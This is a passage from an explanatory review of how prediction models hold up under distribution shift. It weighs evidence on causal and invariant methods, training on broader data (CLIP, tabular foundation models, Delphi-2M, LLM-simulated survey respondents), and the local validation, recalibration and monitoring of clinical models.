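CORAL, which matches the averages and correlations of features across domains, had the highest average accuracy in all three columns. It was 1.8 points ahead of ordinary training when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings on a left-out domain, so their conclusion that no method beat ordinary training by more than one point is slightly too strong. However, none of the improvements was statistically significant. A larger standard network raised the accuracy of ordinary training by 3.7 points, more than any special method did.

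The most informative result is on the colored digits, where IRM beat ordinary training by ten points when settings were chosen on target data, but by only half a point when they were chosen on the training domains. Color improves accuracy on the training domains, so choosing settings by accuracy there favors a model that uses it. IRM may be able to find the right model on this task, but a user without target labels would probably not select that model.

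*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found something similar with medical data. Specialized methods clearly beat ordinary training only when the researchers added an extremely strong spurious correlation and reversed it in the test data. Even then, the specialized methods did much worse than ordinary training did without the added correlation.

### Do causal predictors do better in practice?

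IRM's failures might only show that causes are hard to find automatically. Nastl and Hardt avoided this problem by choosing the causes by hand. They took 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, and sorted the inputs using published research and expert advice. For diabetes, where the source and target were different racial groups, they counted four of the 25 inputs as clear causes, including education and former smoking. A wider set of 17 also included arguable causes such as obesity and diet, though these may also change after a diagnosis. Six inputs, such as high blood pressure, were probably effects of diabetes.

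They trained many kinds of model on each set of inputs, about 42,000 models in total. On all 16 tasks, the models with every input had the highest accuracy in both source and target, within the margin of error. The wider causal set also did at least as well as the clear causes on all 16. Using only causal inputs did not reduce the loss of accuracy from source to target either. The shift gap was significantly smaller with all inputs than with clear causes on seven tasks. Clear causes had the smaller gap only on hospital mortality, because the model predicted the more common outcome for nearly everyone.

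The results for variables that are effects of the outcome partly support the third view. Five tasks included such variables, and on two of them, models using only effects did extremely badly in the target population. But adding the effects to the causes improved accuracy in the target population on all five tasks.

In the eight tasks with enough data to try IRM and four related methods, none of the five ever beat standard models trained on the wider causal set. Algorithms that search for causes rarely found any. Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random subsets of the inputs for each task, and almost none significantly beat the full set. The exceptions were all in the task of predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly. There, dropping the skill being tested from the inputs improved target accuracy, although that skill is almost certainly a cause of the outcome.

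This is strong evidence against selecting only known causes from an ordinary table of data. It is weaker evidence about whether causal relations hold in other populations, because on seven of the tasks the clear causes carried so little information that the models mostly predicted the more common outcome.

### Were the tests fair?

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025), Machlanski, Riley and colleagues re-examined three of the tasks where causal models had done worst. Many of the supposed causes, such as place of birth in predicting income, had an unstable relation to the outcome, while many of the other inputs had a stable one. They concluded that Nastl and Hardt had either misclassified some inputs or lacked data on other causes that differed between populations. The theory requires data on all the causes, which few real datasets contain.

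They also simulated an outcome that depended on one stable input and several inputs whose effects reversed in the target population. The model that used only the stable input performed best. This shows the value of stability more than of causality, because the inputs whose effects reversed were also causes of the outcome in the simulation's equation.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, object more broadly that a benchmark can show the benefit of ignoring a spurious correlation only if the correlation changes enough to do harm in the target. On most popular benchmarks, models with higher source accuracy also have higher target accuracy, a pattern that Salaudeen and colleagues argue would disappear if the correlation did such harm. *Spawrious* (2023) similarly notes that, apart from the colored digits, DomainBed's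 collections do not focus on spurious correlations.

Averages can also hide the harm. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that the overall pattern can come from mixing very different target cases. Recognizing chest tubes could make a model more accurate for most patients but less accurate for the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

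Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, accept the results but attribute them instead to hidden confounders, which are unrecorded variables that affect both the inputs and the outcome. For example, when predicting who receives food stamps, a state's economic policies may affect both household income and eligibility. The observed relation between income and food stamps then differs between states, even if income is a true cause. An input that is not a cause can help prediction by carrying information about the policies. This fits Zadrozny's advice to include variables that affect selection.

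In one of their simulations, the outcome rose with the input within every environment, but a model trained on all the environments together predicted that it would fall as the input rose. Models trained with IRM and Group DRO had similar errors. Adding information about each environment, such as its average input, corrected the direction, and adding an input related to the confounder improved the predictions further.

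Their evidence from real data is less convincing. On eight of the datasets that Nastl and Hardt used, boosted trees averaged 69.9% target accuracy using only clear causes, 76.7% with arguable causes added and 77.0% with all inputs. Almost all of the gain therefore came from inputs that may well be causes. For a standard neural network, accuracy fell slightly when the remaining inputs were added, from 73.8% to 73.3%.

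Reddy and colleagues also estimated how much the relation between inputs and outcome differed between environments, using a measure of information that cannot exceed 1 bit for a yes-or-no outcome. They report values of about 2 for seven of the eight datasets, so something is wrong with the estimates. Even correct values would not have answered the question, because a changed mechanism would produce the same result.

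Some newer evidence favors causal methods. *CAFE* (2026) describes a system that uses an estimated causal graph as a loose guide when it builds new features, without excluding everything else. On US census tasks, the system kept 91% to 95% of its source performance when moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. In two of these three shifts, a rival system that built features from correlations did worse in the target than a model with the raw inputs. Causal knowledge may therefore be more useful for guiding how features are built than for deciding which ones to exclude.

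### A test that could decide

The question of whether invariant methods work when a spurious correlation turns harmful has been confused with the question of how often that happens. To answer the first question, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* proposes tests in which the non-causal associations reverse in the target population or become much weaker relative to noise. But researchers who keep only datasets where ordinary training is likely to fail cannot use them to estimate how common such failures are.

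A better test would start from real changes, chosen before anyone knows which method performs best. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest natural interventions such as a pandemic, and Nastl and Hardt mention a change in a hospital's information system. Researchers would choose every method's settings without target labels, then use those labels to check which relations had changed. They would compare models that use only causes of the outcome, models that use all inputs, and models that add measurements of suspected confounders.

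If the third view is right, models that use only causes will predict better than models that use all inputs wherever the causes' relation to the outcome held and the other inputs' relations to it changed a lot. If Reddy and colleagues are right, the relation between the recorded causes and the outcome will often have changed too, and measuring the confounders should help more than removing inputs. If models that use all inputs usually predict better, as in the 16 tasks, harmful reversals are probably too rare to justify discarding useful information in advance.

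A few labeled target cases would often make the choice easier. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give the example of predicting skin cancer in a population with different skin tones. An analyst knows that one symptom will look different there but is unsure about another, so there are two candidate models, one with only the causes and one that adds the uncertain symptom. For linear regression, they proved that the number of labeled target cases needed to benefit from such a list grows roughly as

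log(number of candidate models) / (difference in target error between the best candidate and the others)

This assumes plenty of source data and a limited shift in the inputs. With fewer labeled cases, no method can reliably identify the better candidate. In the toxin example, if hospital C's equipment reads ten units too high, the exposure-only model has an error of 10 and the two-input model has an error of 84. With a difference that large, a few patients with known outcomes would probably be enough to choose between them.

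## Fourth view: train on larger and more varied data

In DomainBed, switching to a larger standard network raised target accuracy more than any of the special methods did. People who hold the fourth view think this is usually the case. They would train the most accurate model they could on the broadest data they could collect and expect it to be robust, rather than correct the sample, prepare for the worst population or discard unstable inputs.

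### A new test set for old models

The evidence for this view began with a replication, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10.

Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder for the models, though apparently not for people. Another possible reason was that researchers had gradually tuned their models to the original test images by reusing them for years. In that case, the most heavily tuned models should have lost the most accuracy, which would have changed the ranking. But the ranking hardly changed, and each point of accuracy gained on the original test set brought more than a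 point on the new one.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern elsewhere. They trained more than 3,000 models, from logistic regression to large neural networks, and plotted each model's target accuracy against its source accuracy on a scale that stretches out values near 0% and 100%. On many datasets the models lay close to a straight line. The line explained 99.6% of the variation on the new ImageNet test set, and 98.4% for satellite images taken in later years than the training images.

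Changing a network's size, training time or number of training images changed its source and target accuracy together, along the same line. More data of the same kind therefore made models more accurate in the target, but only as much as their higher source accuracy predicted. Where such a line holds, a user can choose the model with the best source accuracy without measuring robustness separately.

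### Why the accuracies line up

Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical explanation. Suppose there are two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and each case has d inputs. The inputs are centered on yμ, where μ is a list of d numbers, and vary around that center with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ predicts the sign of θ·x, so

source accuracy = Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖))

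where Φ is the area to the left under the standard normal curve and ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. In the target, the class centers move from μ to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and the standard deviation becomes γσ. Then

target accuracy = Φ((α × θ·μ + β × θ·Δ) / (γσ‖θ‖))

When there are many inputs, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to θ, so θ·Δ is close to zero. Dropping that term gives

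Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy)

The slope α/γ is the same for every classifier, so all of them lie on one line through the origin when accuracies are plotted on a probit scale. If the slope is 0.7, a model with 90% source accuracy has 81.5% target accuracy, and a model with 95% has 87.5%. Target accuracy therefore rises by six points when source accuracy rises by five, which is the pattern Recht and colleagues saw.

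The argument holds only if the shift is unrelated to anything the models learned. This is plausible when a second team photographs the same kinds of object a few years later, but less so when a hospital changes its equipment or admits a different group of patients, because such changes may affect the inputs a model depends on.

### When the line breaks or reverses

The line also requires the noise in every feature to change by the same proportion. Suppose one classifier uses a coarse feature of an image that averages +2 in one class and −2 in the other, with a standard deviation of 2. Another uses a fine detail that averages +0.1 or −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Both are 84% accurate. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to both features leaves the first classifier at 84% but lowers the second to 67%. Noise that doubled each feature's variance within each class would instead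 lower both to 76%.

Miller and colleagues tested this idea on CIFAR-10. Source accuracy explained 44% of the variation in target accuracy when they added the same amount of noise in every direction, and 93% when the noise varied in the same way as the images.

Their clearest exception was the medical task of finding tumor tissue on slides from a hospital that was not in the training data and that stained and scanned its slides differently. Among models that were 95% accurate on the source data, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Pretraining on ImageNet did not make the results more predictable. Randomly altering the training images reduced the spread but did not remove it.

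The relation can also reverse. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) documents real cases in which models with higher source accuracy had lower target accuracy. The example of a toxin and a laboratory test shows how this can happen. Using the test greatly improved predictions at hospital A but made them much worse at a hospital whose equipment read ten units too high. Adding more patients from hospital A would only have made the estimates of the same weights more precise. The 2022 paper also argues that more data from a biased source are still biased, so collecting them without curation is unlikely to prevent reversals.

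Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that wrong labels combined with irrelevant inputs can be enough to reverse the relation between accuracy on the training population and accuracy on the target population. A flexible model can fit a wrong label only by using details unrelated to the outcome, and those details may be quite different in the target population. Medical records often contain both mistaken diagnoses and many irrelevant inputs, so this could well matter in hospitals.

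### What made CLIP more robust

In 2021 OpenAI trained CLIP, a model that learns to match images with their captions, on 400 million pairs from the web. CLIP's accuracy was 6 points lower on the new ImageNet test set than on the original, compared with a drop of 12 points for most ImageNet models. CLIP had effective robustness, meaning its accuracy on the new data was higher than the trend for ordinary models would predict from its original accuracy. Researchers had worked for years on special training methods without achieving this on such tests.

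In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness. Earlier experiments had ruled out the number of images, since training on random subsets only moves models along the line. To test the role of language, they recovered the original Flickr captions of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. Models trained on these captions were no more robust than models trained on class labels for the same photographs. Using CLIP's type of training objective on ImageNet alone also added little or no robustness. Changing the wording of the prompts used to query CLIP sometimes raised effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate, and mixing in random guesses had the same effect.

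That left the choice of images as a possible explanation for CLIP's robustness. Fang and colleagues trained a network on about 15 million Flickr photographs from YFCC without their captions. They then taught it class names using 1.7 million of the photographs, which they labeled by searching the captions for those names. The network had 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained on all the photographs and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two models had similar effective robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP was robust because its training images were more diverse.

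The experiments are good evidence against the other four causes but weaker evidence for diversity itself, because ImageNet and YFCC differ in many other ways. Shi and colleagues also found that measuring source accuracy only on ImageNet makes models trained on YFCC look better than they are, so part of the YFCC advantage may come from how accuracy was measured.

Training on a wide collection of images might help because it teaches the model features that work on any image, or because the collection already includes images like those in the test. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, separated these explanations for drawings, paintings and other artistic images. They labeled thousands of web images by hand, trained classifiers to tell artistic images from photographs, and used them to sort a collection of 200 million images similar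 to CLIP's training data. At least 7.9% of the collection, or 16 million images, were artistic, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet.

They then trained CLIP on 57 million photographs from the same collection, with the artistic images filtered out. This model did much worse on drawings and paintings than CLIP usually does. In earlier work, members of the team had removed only near-copies of the test images, and CLIP had remained robust, but that training data still contained at least 12 million artistic images.

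A large part of CLIP's robustness to drawings therefore came from drawings in its training data. This supports collecting more varied data, but not simply more data of the same kind. By the same logic, a medical model trained on millions of additional patients under 65 should not be expected to do well on patients over 80.

### Foundation models for tables

Most medical and social data come as tables, and there is no equivalent of the web from which to collect them. Developers of tabular foundation models instead pretrain networks on a huge number of tables, many of them artificial.

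Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine of these networks on three shifts. In the first, the networks predicted who would vote in the South using survey data from the rest of the United States. In the second, they predicted which children had high levels of lead in their blood, for households at a different level of poverty than those in the training data. In the third, they predicted who would repay a home loan in a population where repayment was more or less common than in the training data.

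Loza and colleagues report that every model performed worse under shift. The gaps in AUROC ranged from 0.003 to 0.060, with the largest losses on childhood lead and the smallest on voting. Models with higher source AUROC usually had higher target AUROC, as with images. Some of the gaps are imprecise because the source test for home loans covered only 278 people, which gives an AUROC of about 0.72 a standard error of at least 0.03.

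The models that Loza and colleagues classed as pretrained on real data had the highest AUROC in the target populations, with a median of about 0.78 compared with 0.77 for those pretrained on synthetic data. The average shift gap was no smaller for the real-data models, at 0.019 compared with 0.012. Loza and colleagues infer that real data make models better but not more robust. However, their grouping is doubtful, because they count TabFM as pretrained on real data but also describe it as trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic datasets. The other models in that group are versions of TabPFN, a family that *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) describes as trained on synthetic data too. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the value of real tables.

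*Beyond IID* (2026) reports a much larger test, of 11 models on 142 datasets. Three of the models were foundation models. These did best on small datasets and on random splits, where training and test cases come from the same pool. With up to 100,000 training records, they remained competitive at predicting later periods from earlier ones. But they did worse than decision trees and conventional neural networks when whole groups, such as hospitals or countries, were missing from the training data.

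The foundation models were also outperformed on larger datasets, but partly because two of the three did not run on more than 100,000 training records, and the benchmark filled in their missing scores with those of a basic random forest. The result for unseen groups matters more here, because moving a model to a new hospital means using it on an unseen group.

### Training on simulated change

If a network handles the kinds of data it met in pretraining, its developers could include distribution shift among them. Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024), in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, did this for changes over time. They generated millions of artificial datasets, each in the following way:

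1. A program draws a random causal model, a network of variables in which each value depends on a weighted sum of its causes plus noise.
2. A second random causal model takes the date as its input and determines how some of those weights change over time. Most of the weights stay fixed.
3. The program generates cases for a series of dates, then picks some variables as inputs and one as the outcome.
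4. The network sees the dated cases from earlier periods with their outcomes, predicts the outcomes in later periods, and adjusts its parameters to reduce its errors.

For example, if an input's effect on the outcome is 0.2 in the first year, 0.3 in the second and 0.4 in the third, an ordinary model fitted to all three years would estimate an effect of about 0.3. A network trained on many steady trends can learn to use 0.5 for the fourth year. Because the weights can change anywhere in the causal model, the simulations include covariate shift, label shift, concept shift and mixtures of them.

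Helli and colleagues tested the network on 18 datasets, eight of them artificial. Its average accuracy in later periods was 74.4%, compared with 68.8% for the strongest competitor, and its AUROC was 0.832, compared with 0.786. These are large gains, given how rarely special methods beat ordinary training on real shifts.

Nguyen and colleagues later tested the network on 14 datasets of their own and found that it did not close the gap between source and target performance. They report an average change of −1.4 points under shift, apparently a loss of accuracy, and −2.2 points on the datasets where the shift actually hurt performance. Performance was clearly worse on three image datasets, including Waterbirds, in which the usual link between a bird and its background breaks down.

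This test put the method at a disadvantage, because changes of background or visual style are not gradual trends over time. But users often can't tell in advance which kind of change will occur. As with CLIP and drawings, the training helped with the kinds of variation it included, and there is little sign that it helped with others.

### A disease model trained on volunteers

Delphi-2M is a test of how well a model works on other populations when its training data are large but not very varied. In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) adapted the design of an early GPT language model to medical histories, so that it predicts a person's next diagnosis instead of the next word. The model covers more than 1,000 diseases and also predicts how long the diagnosis will take to occur. They trained it on data from 402,799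 participants in UK Biobank, who are healthier on average than the population they volunteered from.

They then applied it, without retraining, to 1.93 million people in Danish national registries. The average AUROC across diseases was 0.67, compared with 0.69 when the model predicted later diagnoses in UK Biobank. The loss is small, especially since the Danish data had no information on smoking, alcohol or body mass. The diseases it predicted well were mostly the same in both countries. These results are encouraging about ranking, but AUROC does not measure whether the predicted rates were right for Danes.

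Shmatko and colleagues found that Delphi-2M had learned several patterns that came from how the data were collected, as well as how diseases develop. UK Biobank recruited living people aged about 40 to 70, so its records contain no deaths before recruitment, and the model's mortality estimates reflect this. Hospital records were also missing for some people. For diseases recorded only in hospitals, the model predicted rates ten times higher on average for people who already had another hospital record. Part of this difference is real, since people who have been in hospital are often sicker, but part of it only reflects whose records were available. The model would score better on a held-out test within UK Biobank by using such patterns.

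Delphi can also generate artificial medical histories. A second version, trained only on these, had an average AUROC of 0.74 on real UK Biobank participants, compared with 0.76 for the original. The artificial histories preserved most of the useful patterns, but they could not add the kinds of people whom UK Biobank had missed.

### Language models as stand-ins for populations

Language models are trained on text about a far wider range of people than any health study has recruited, so some researchers use them to simulate survey respondents or patients. Keough (2026) tested this idea in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*. He asked four inexpensive models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.7) to fill in mental health questionnaires as people from 120 demographic groups, and to follow the statistical likelihood of symptoms in each group. He compared their 28,800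 responses with NHANES, a nationally representative US survey.

The table shows average scores on a depression questionnaire that runs from 0 to 24.

| | Survey | Simulation | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 4.25 | 9.73 | 5.48 |
| Middle income | 3.12 | 6.27 | 3.15 |
| High income | 2.23 | 4.98 | 2.75 |
| White | 2.91 | 7.15 | 4.24 |
| Black | 3.24 | 7.01 | 3.77 |
| Hispanic | 3.15 | 7.11 | 3.96 |
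| Asian | 2.16 | 6.08 | 3.92 |

The models inflated every group's score by 2.8 to 5.5 points. In the survey, Black and Hispanic adults had slightly higher average scores than White adults. Two of the models shrank each of these differences, and the other two erased or reversed them. Yet the individual cases looked realistic enough that a doctor reviewing them one at a time would have had little reason for suspicion. Among those with high scores, 97.3% satisfied the diagnostic rule that depression must include low mood or a loss of interest.

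Some of the excess may come from the comparison, because half of the prompts presented the person as a patient at intake, and people who seek psychiatric care are more depressed than the general public. Compared with people entering treatment for severe symptoms, the simulated scores were too low. But the excess also appeared with first-person prompts. It shrank when Keough used survey data from 2021 to 2023, when reported depression was higher, but the smallest excess was still 1.8 points.

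Keough argues that no recalibration could repair the simulations, partly because the errors for race, income and other traits do not simply add up. That seems too strong for average scores, since correcting each trait separately left errors of about 0.4 points in individual groups, far less than the original inflation. His argument is more convincing for how symptoms occur together, which also varied between groups. Estimating the correction also requires the survey data that the simulation was meant to replace. The results apply to cheap models available in early 2026, and stronger ones may do better.

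### Giving the model its context

A broadly trained model may contain the right knowledge and still fail to apply it to a particular patient. *Scaling medical AI across clinical contexts* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026) discusses these "contextual errors", which are outputs that seem reasonable but ignore something important about the patient or the setting. The preprint version, *One Patient, Many Contexts* (Li, Reis and colleagues, 2025), attributes them mainly to distribution shift between hospitals, regions or populations, and to training on general medical literature and exam questions, which leave out much of the complexity of real care.

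One of its examples is an emergency patient who has not followed up on a referral to a cancer specialist. A system might suggest sending a reminder, but a reminder will not help if the patient lives far from the clinic and has no transport. Another example is an international risk score that ignores how common a disease is in each region.

Li, Reis and colleagues propose "context switching", in which a model adjusts its reasoning to the specialty, place, patient and available data while in use, without retraining. For instance, it might rely on tissue images when they are available, and otherwise on blood tests and notes. They accept that nobody can train a model on every combination of circumstances, and would instead test models on a varied set of combinations to find where the models fail. The article reports no experiments, so there is no evidence yet of how well this would work.

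If a disease is rarer in one region but produces the same symptoms there, correcting for label shift requires only the local frequency of the disease. In other cases, the adjustment requires information the model lacks. A model given only the identical clinic records of the two hypothetical towns could not identify which town they came from, however broad its training, without information about how the clinics selected their patients.

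## Fifth view: test and update the model wherever it is used

Researchers could soon tell the two hypothetical towns apart by collecting outcomes in each. Among 500 residents picked at random, about 30 would have the disease in the first town and about 96 in the second. Many researchers who work on clinical prediction models rely on this kind of local evidence. They think a model's robustness depends on the setting, and that users should therefore test a model wherever they plan to use it, correct it there and keep checking it.

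Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that no single test can settle whether a model works, because patients and measurement methods differ between places and change over time. For example, researchers tested one model of death from COVID-19 on 24 groups of hospital patients from 16 countries. On average, 65 patients died for every 100 deaths the model predicted. But the 95% range for a new group ran from 23 to 189, so a hospital adopting the model could not know whether it would predict about four times as many deaths as occurred or only about half as many.

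A model's performance can depend as much on how the data were collected as on the patients. A model that detected hip fractures on X-rays had an AUROC of 0.78 on a random test set. The AUROC fell to 0.67 when researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in age, weight, pain and other such characteristics. It fell to 0.52, barely better than chance, when the patients were also similar in details such as the scanner used and the urgency of the order. A hospital with different scanners or practices might therefore not get the original 0.78.

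EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery, increasingly overestimated the risk over time. Across 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland, it predicted a death rate of 5.6% in 2001, when 4.1% of patients died. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, but 2.8% died. Patients had become older, which raised the predictions, while surgery and aftercare had probably improved. The AUROC showed no steady decline. Flexible models have the same problem. Researchers trained several kinds of model, including random forests and neural networks, to predict kidney injury in US veterans' hospitals in 2003. Over the next nine years, all of them increasingly overestimated the risk.

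### Testing a model in a new place

Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, divide an external validation study into five steps:

1. Find data that represent the people and setting where the model will be used.
2. Calculate the model's prediction for each person, without refitting the model.
3. Compare the predictions with the outcomes, checking both ranking and calibration.
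4. Work out whether decisions based on the predictions would do more good than harm.
5. Report the methods and results in full.

The first step rules out many convenient datasets. UK Biobank, for instance, cannot show how a model works in adults under 40.

Riley and colleagues illustrate the steps with a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. Its developers used 2,188 patients from one region of a large trial, and the test used the trial's other 38,642. The AUROC was 0.81 and the observed-to-expected ratio was 1.01, but the calibration slope was 0.72. Predictions up to about 15% were accurate, while those above 20% were too high. Dividing the patients into ten equal groups by predicted risk would have hidden most of this error, because nine of the groups had predictions below 20%. Riley and colleagues therefore recommend plotting a smooth curve through all the individual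 predictions.

For the fourth step, they use net benefit. If doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk is at least t, then

net benefit = (share correctly treated) − (share treated unnecessarily) × t / (1 − t)

A threshold of 10% implies that it is worth treating nine patients who do not need treatment in order to treat one who does. Suppose 80 of 1,000 patients will die without treatment, and the model flags 200 patients, including 60 of the 80. The net benefit is 0.060 − 0.140/9, or 0.044. Treating everyone would score −0.022, which is worse than the score of 0 for treating nobody. In the heart attack example, using the model beat treating everyone at every threshold, despite the poor slope. The model's worst errors were among patients at such high risk that doctors would probably have treated them anyway.

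These results are unreliable when too few people in the test data had the outcome. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated 100 validation studies of a COVID-19 model, each with 100 patients. Although they made the model perfectly calibrated, the estimated risk for patients with predictions below 5% ranged from about 0% to 30% across the studies. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, support the common rule of thumb of including at least 100 people who have the outcome, and ideally 200.

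Riley and colleagues instead calculate the number of patients needed for each model. For the COVID-19 model, 347 patients were enough to estimate the AUROC and 423 to estimate the observed-to-expected ratio. Estimating the calibration slope with a 95% confidence interval 0.3 wide required 949 patients, 408 of them with the outcome. An interval 0.2 wide would have required 2,137 patients.

Few models get this much testing. *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models*, a 2026 review of models for a complication of kidney dialysis, found that only one of seven models had been externally validated and none had been tested prospectively.

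### Three levels of updating

If a test shows that the predictions are wrong, an analyst can correct them at three levels:

1. Change the intercept: logit(new risk) = a + logit(old risk).
2. Change the intercept and slope: logit(new risk) = a + b × logit(old risk).
3. Refit the model, estimating the effect of every input again and perhaps adding new inputs.

Suppose a hospital finds that only 10% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome. The log-odds of 20% are −1.39 and those of 10% are −2.20, so the intercept must fall by 0.81. This multiplies the odds of every prediction by 0.44, so a prediction of 50% becomes 31%. The correction for label shift has the same form, but there the analyst infers the change from an assumption rather than from local outcomes.

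Estimating an intercept takes relatively little data. With 500 such patients, 50 of whom have the outcome, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about −1.10 to −0.52. With 100 patients and 10 outcomes, it runs from −1.46 to −0.16, and the corrected value of the 50% prediction could be from 19% to 46%.

Changing only the intercept is not enough when high and low predictions have different errors. Suppose a model's slope is 0.72, as in the heart attack example, and its 5% predictions are right. A prediction of 60% should then be 37%. An intercept change large enough to correct the 60% prediction would also lower the 5% prediction to 2%. Setting the intercept to −0.82 and the slope to 0.72 corrects the high predictions and keeps the 5% prediction at 5%.

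As long as the slope is positive, neither change alters the ranking of patients, so neither can improve the AUROC. Only refitting can help if, for instance, a new treatment has made an input less important. But refitting a model with 20 inputs means estimating 21 numbers from local data, and a small hospital may end up with a worse model than the one it replaced. A sensible compromise is to pull the new estimates toward the old ones, and to use a more extensive update only if it clearly improves predictions on data not used in the update.

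### Scheduled and triggered updates

A hospital can update a model on a fixed schedule, such as once a year, or when monitoring suggests that something has changed. A fixed schedule is simple and corrects slow drift that monitoring might never detect. However, it can leave a sudden error in place for months, and it may adjust a model that was fine.

A triggered update depends on where the hospital sets the alarm. Suppose 100 patients a month each have a predicted risk of 20%. If the model is right, an average of 20 will have the outcome each month, with a standard deviation of 4. If the true risk falls to 10%, an alarm set at two standard deviations from 20 has about an 80% chance of going off in the first month. But in a year when nothing changes, it has about a 50% chance of going off at least once. Setting it at three standard deviations cuts that chance to about 5%, but the alarm then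 takes an average of three months to detect the drop to 10%. At a hospital with a tenth as many patients, either alarm would be much slower.

A hospital might combine the two approaches by reviewing calibration every year and investigating sooner if an alarm goes off. It should investigate before updating the model, because the cause may be a broken data feed. In that case, the hospital should repair the feed instead of retraining the model to compensate.

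### Four systems after deployment

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) reports on four AI systems at one large healthcare organization, each followed for 18 to 24 months after staff began using it. Nobody changed the models during that time. The table gives results at validation, in the first six months of use, and afterwards.

| | AUROC | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
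| Deterioration on wards | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 0.02, −0.18, −0.36 |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 0.01, −0.21, −0.41 |
| Diagnosis in clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | −0.01, −0.09, −0.17 |
| Risk from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 0.00, −0.08, −0.19 |

All four got worse on every measure. By the end, the sepsis system's predicted odds were about 1.5 times too high, if Kopanitsa calculated the intercept in the usual way.

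Kopanitsa concludes that calibration fails before ranking. The first two systems support this, since over 40% of their eventual loss in calibration slope occurred in the first six months, compared with at most a quarter of their eventual loss in AUROC. The timing was more similar in the other two, and the scan system had already lost three points of AUROC by six months, so monitoring only calibration would be a mistake.

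The steady decline is good evidence that one successful validation does not show a model will keep performing well. If the validation results had just been lucky, performance should have dropped at once and then stayed level. But four anonymous systems at one organization cannot show how common such declines are. Kopanitsa also excluded systems that staff had retrained, so the study does not show how much updating would have helped. Worse calibration was more closely associated with missing and late inputs than with changes in patients' demographics, so better data feeds might have prevented some of the decline.

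### The Epic Deterioration Index in 11 hospitals

An accurate model helps patients only if it changes their care. The Epic Deterioration Index estimates which hospital patients are about to become dangerously ill, using data such as vital signs, laboratory results and nurses' assessments. The hospital group RWJBarnabas Health first tried it at one hospital, where staff refined the alerts and monitored its performance, then introduced it at ten more. According to *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026), the system recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes and alerts an emergency team when the score passes 60.

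Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* summarizes the results for 23,132 high-risk patients. The death rate fell from 23.1% before the change to 18.6% after it. The emergency teams responded in 37.5% of high-risk hospital stays, up from 25.3%, without a significant increase in transfers to intensive care.

A before-and-after comparison cannot prove the benefit, although Pennic writes that the study "proved" it. Staffing, treatments or the patients themselves may also have changed. The odds of death fell by 24% in the raw figures and by 18% after adjusting for patients' risk, so the later patients were probably at somewhat lower risk to begin with. Unrecorded differences could account for more of the fall.

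The index also defined who counted as high-risk. If training led nurses to record warning signs more carefully, more mildly ill patients might have passed 60, which would lower the death rate in that group without saving anyone. This is unlikely to explain the whole fall, because the group would have had to grow by a third if the added patients had a 5% risk of death.

Even if the benefit is real, the index may not be its only cause, since the researchers attribute it to a combination of staff education, greater awareness and automatic alerts. The study therefore gives some encouragement for introducing a model carefully, but it did not compare an updated model with one left unchanged.

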